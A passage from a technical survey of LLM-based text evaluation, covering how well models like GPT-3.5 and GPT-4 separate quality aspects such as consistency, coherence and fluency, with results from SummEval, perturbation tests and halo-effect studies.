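Factual consistency remains difficult to evaluate, even with more recent models. In 2025, Larionov and colleagues reported Kendall's τ values for consistency on SummEval ranging from 0.228 for R1 Llama 70B to 0.565 for DeepSeek-R1. The value published for GPT-4 in 2023 was 0.425.

A model's performance on consistency also barely predicts its performance on coherence. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better than Llama 3.3 70B on consistency (0.312 against 0.293) and far worse on coherence (0.142 against 0.487). Across the ten models, with o3-mini at high effort, the two sets of results correlate at about −0.05. A backbone chosen for its SummEval average could therefore be poor at finding false statements.

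SummEval is also a weak test of this because 86.7% of its summaries have a perfect human score for consistency. A typical article therefore has only about two imperfect summaries out of 16, and a metric's τ depends largely on where it ranks those two. A developer who wants to block unfaithful summaries also needs a fixed cut-off that catches them, which a good ranking doesn't guarantee.

### One score under several names

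A metric can agree with people on every aspect without telling the aspects apart. Take four aspects whose human ratings have the same correlation ρ with each other, and a metric that ignores the requested aspect and always returns the average of the four ratings. Its Pearson correlation with each aspect is

√((1 + 3ρ) / 4)

A metric that measured only the average of SummEval's four aspects would correlate with each aspect at 0.69 if the aspects had equal variance and correlated with one another at 0.3, and at 0.50 if they were unrelated. G-Eval's average rank correlation on SummEval with GPT-4 was 0.523, so correlations of that size don't show that a metric distinguishes coherence from relevance. To show that, a metric's coherence scores should agree with people's coherence ratings more closely than with their relevance ratings.

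Fu and colleagues ran a relevant experiment, though for another purpose. They took human ratings of how interesting dialogue replies were and scored the same replies by asking text-curie-001 whether each was interesting. They then added other qualities to the question, starting with those whose human ratings correlated most with interest. The final question asked whether the reply was interesting, specific, engaging, relevant, correct, understandable, semantically appropriate and fluent.

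| Qualities in the question | Rank correlation with ratings of interest |
|---|---|
| Interesting | 0.369 |
| Adding "engaging" | 0.407 |
| Adding "specific" | 0.486 |
| Adding "correct" | 0.500 |
| Adding "relevant" | 0.513 |
| Adding "understandable" | 0.509 |
| Adding "semantically appropriate" | 0.514 |
| Adding "fluent" | 0.503 |

These figures are from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 0.308 for the plain question and 0.514 for five qualities. The 0.308 is the model's result in the main dialogue experiment, which used a different question, and the appendix reaches 0.514 only with seven qualities. The gain is therefore about 0.14 or 0.21, depending on the starting point. The longer question brought text-curie-001 up to the level of text-davinci-001, which has about 26 times as many parameters and scored 0.501 with the plain question.

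Fu and colleagues conclude that adding closely related aspects to a definition improves the evaluation. Most of the gain came from "engaging" and "specific", which may spell out what the raters meant by an interesting reply. But a question about several qualities also matched the ratings of interest better than a question about interest alone. The combined score might agree just as well with ratings of relevance or correctness, which would make it closer to a score for general quality. Fu and colleagues tested combined definitions only for interest, and they don't report how well the combined score agrees with ratings of other aspects.

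Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) made the more direct comparison in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* They had GPT-3.5 analyse and then rate SummEval's summaries, the protocol that had worked best for Chiang and Lee. Some of its scores for one aspect agreed better with people's ratings of another. Its scores for different aspects were also more alike than people's were. GPT-4 agreed with people better than GPT-3.5 did, with an average Pearson correlation of 0.632 against 0.515, but it seemed to mix the aspects more.

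Random error could explain part of the difference between models and people, because it weakens the correlation between ratings of different aspects. If two aspects truly correlate at 0.6, and 70% of the variation in each set of human ratings is real, the ratings will correlate at only 0.42. The average of 20 model answers contains much less random error, so the model's scores for the two aspects would correlate more strongly even if it separated them as well as people do.

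### Damaging one quality at a time

Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by damaging texts in known ways. They made 18 damaged versions of each of 1,000 good texts (news summaries, conversation summaries, paraphrases, and sentences written from data). Each kind of damage targeted one aspect, so a metric that separates the aspects should give a lower score for that aspect and leave unrelated scores unchanged. Simple rules produced four kinds of damage, and GPT-4 produced the other 14 from ten hand-written examples of each. Forty human annotators checked a sample to confirm which aspects each kind should affect.

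GPT-3.5 rated the texts from 1 to 5, and the undamaged ones scored close to 5. The table shows how many points it took off for selected kinds of damage.

| Damage | Fluency | Coherence | Grammar | Contradicts the source | Unsupported additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 3.65 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 3.68 | 3.41 |
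| A negation that reverses a fact | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Invented details | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1.18 | 2.17 |

Conflicting facts lowered a text's grammar score almost as much as its score for agreement with the source, although its grammar was fine. They also lowered the coherence score about 19 times as much as putting the sentences in the wrong order did. Spelling mistakes had a milder effect on unrelated aspects. Invented details had fairly little effect on GPT-3.5's scores for unrelated aspects, apart from a drop of 1.10 for simplicity.

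The model also penalized negation too lightly. A single negation reverses a fact as surely as a rewritten sentence does, but it lowered the score by only 0.61 points. The conflicting version may have had a much larger effect because, in the example from Hu and colleagues, it changes nearly every statement in the summary. The football summary above, with one wrong number, is closer to the negation, so a model like GPT-3.5 might give it high marks for everything, including consistency.

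Tested on a fifth of the texts, GPT-4 was better at detecting the intended damage but worse at ignoring irrelevant damage, especially bad grammar and contradictions. Prometheus, an open model trained for evaluation, did worst at both.

More detailed definitions did little to help. Hu and colleagues tried five levels of detail, from the bare term to a description of every score, and GPT-3.5 behaved much the same with all of them. They suggest that the model relies on its own understanding of a word like "fluency". The scores for different aspects became even more alike when the definitions were short. With no criterion, the model still penalised grammatical errors and contradictions, which appears to be its default way of judging a text.

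Other changes to the prompt did not remove the problem either. Hu and colleagues told the model to consider only the stated criterion, had it list the relevant errors first, had it check its own evaluation, and gave it the definitions of the other aspects. Each change helped somewhat, but none brought a large, general improvement. All these results are for models from 2023 and early 2024. GPT-4 wrote most of the damaged texts, so its results may depend on how well it recognises its own edits.

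The test fits a more general requirement set out by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. A valid judge should change its verdict when an edit alters the quality being judged, even if the edit is small, and keep its verdict otherwise. They also trained simple predictors that saw only the surface form of two texts, and these reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets. In MT-Bench, they matched 67.4% of the human votes, where guessing between two answers would match about 50%. A judge can therefore match many human preferences without assessing the quality that the label names.

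### People mix aspects too

Human raters are an imperfect standard for judging whether metrics tell aspects apart. Both GPT-3.5 and the annotators in the damage test largely ignored repetition when judging fluency, even though the definition told them to consider it. Hu and colleagues also cite interviews in which raters confused fluency with grammaticality when the definitions were vague. Unlike GPT-3.5, however, the annotators did best with the detailed definitions, matching the expected pattern 94.4% of the time.

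Researchers in educational testing call this kind of mixing halo, where a rater's overall impression influences every sub-score. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured it in language models and trained human raters who graded student essays. Good essays tend to be good in every respect, so sub-scores correlate even when a rater judges each one separately. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each sub-score from the quality of the essay, the strictness of the rater and the difficulty of the dimension, and measured halo as the correlation between the model's errors on different sub-scores.

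In the planned comparison, the models graded Brazilian essays and the human raters graded American ones, and the models appeared to show more halo (0.26 against 0.15). In a later check, both graded the same American essays on the same dimensions, and the human raters showed more halo than the models.

| Essay set | Models, median | Models, range | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
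| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli finds no credible evidence that models show more halo than trained people, but regards the question as open. The halo estimates depend heavily on the calculation. For the same human raters, they ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed the raters alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when the analysis included the models.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Hu and colleagues' findings on SummEval, because the tasks and measures differ and SummEval's scores are averages over three experts. If the experts' overall impressions differ, averaging cancels some of the halo effect, while 20 answers from one model all reflect the same overall bias.

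When the essay study had six of the cheaper models score each dimension in a separate call to reduce halo, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six. G-Eval already scores each aspect separately, while LLM-Eval scores all aspects in a single answer, which probably makes its scores more alike. Separate calls don't fully solve the problem, though, because GPT-3.5 still confused the aspects in the damage test when Hu and colleagues had it rate one criterion at a time.
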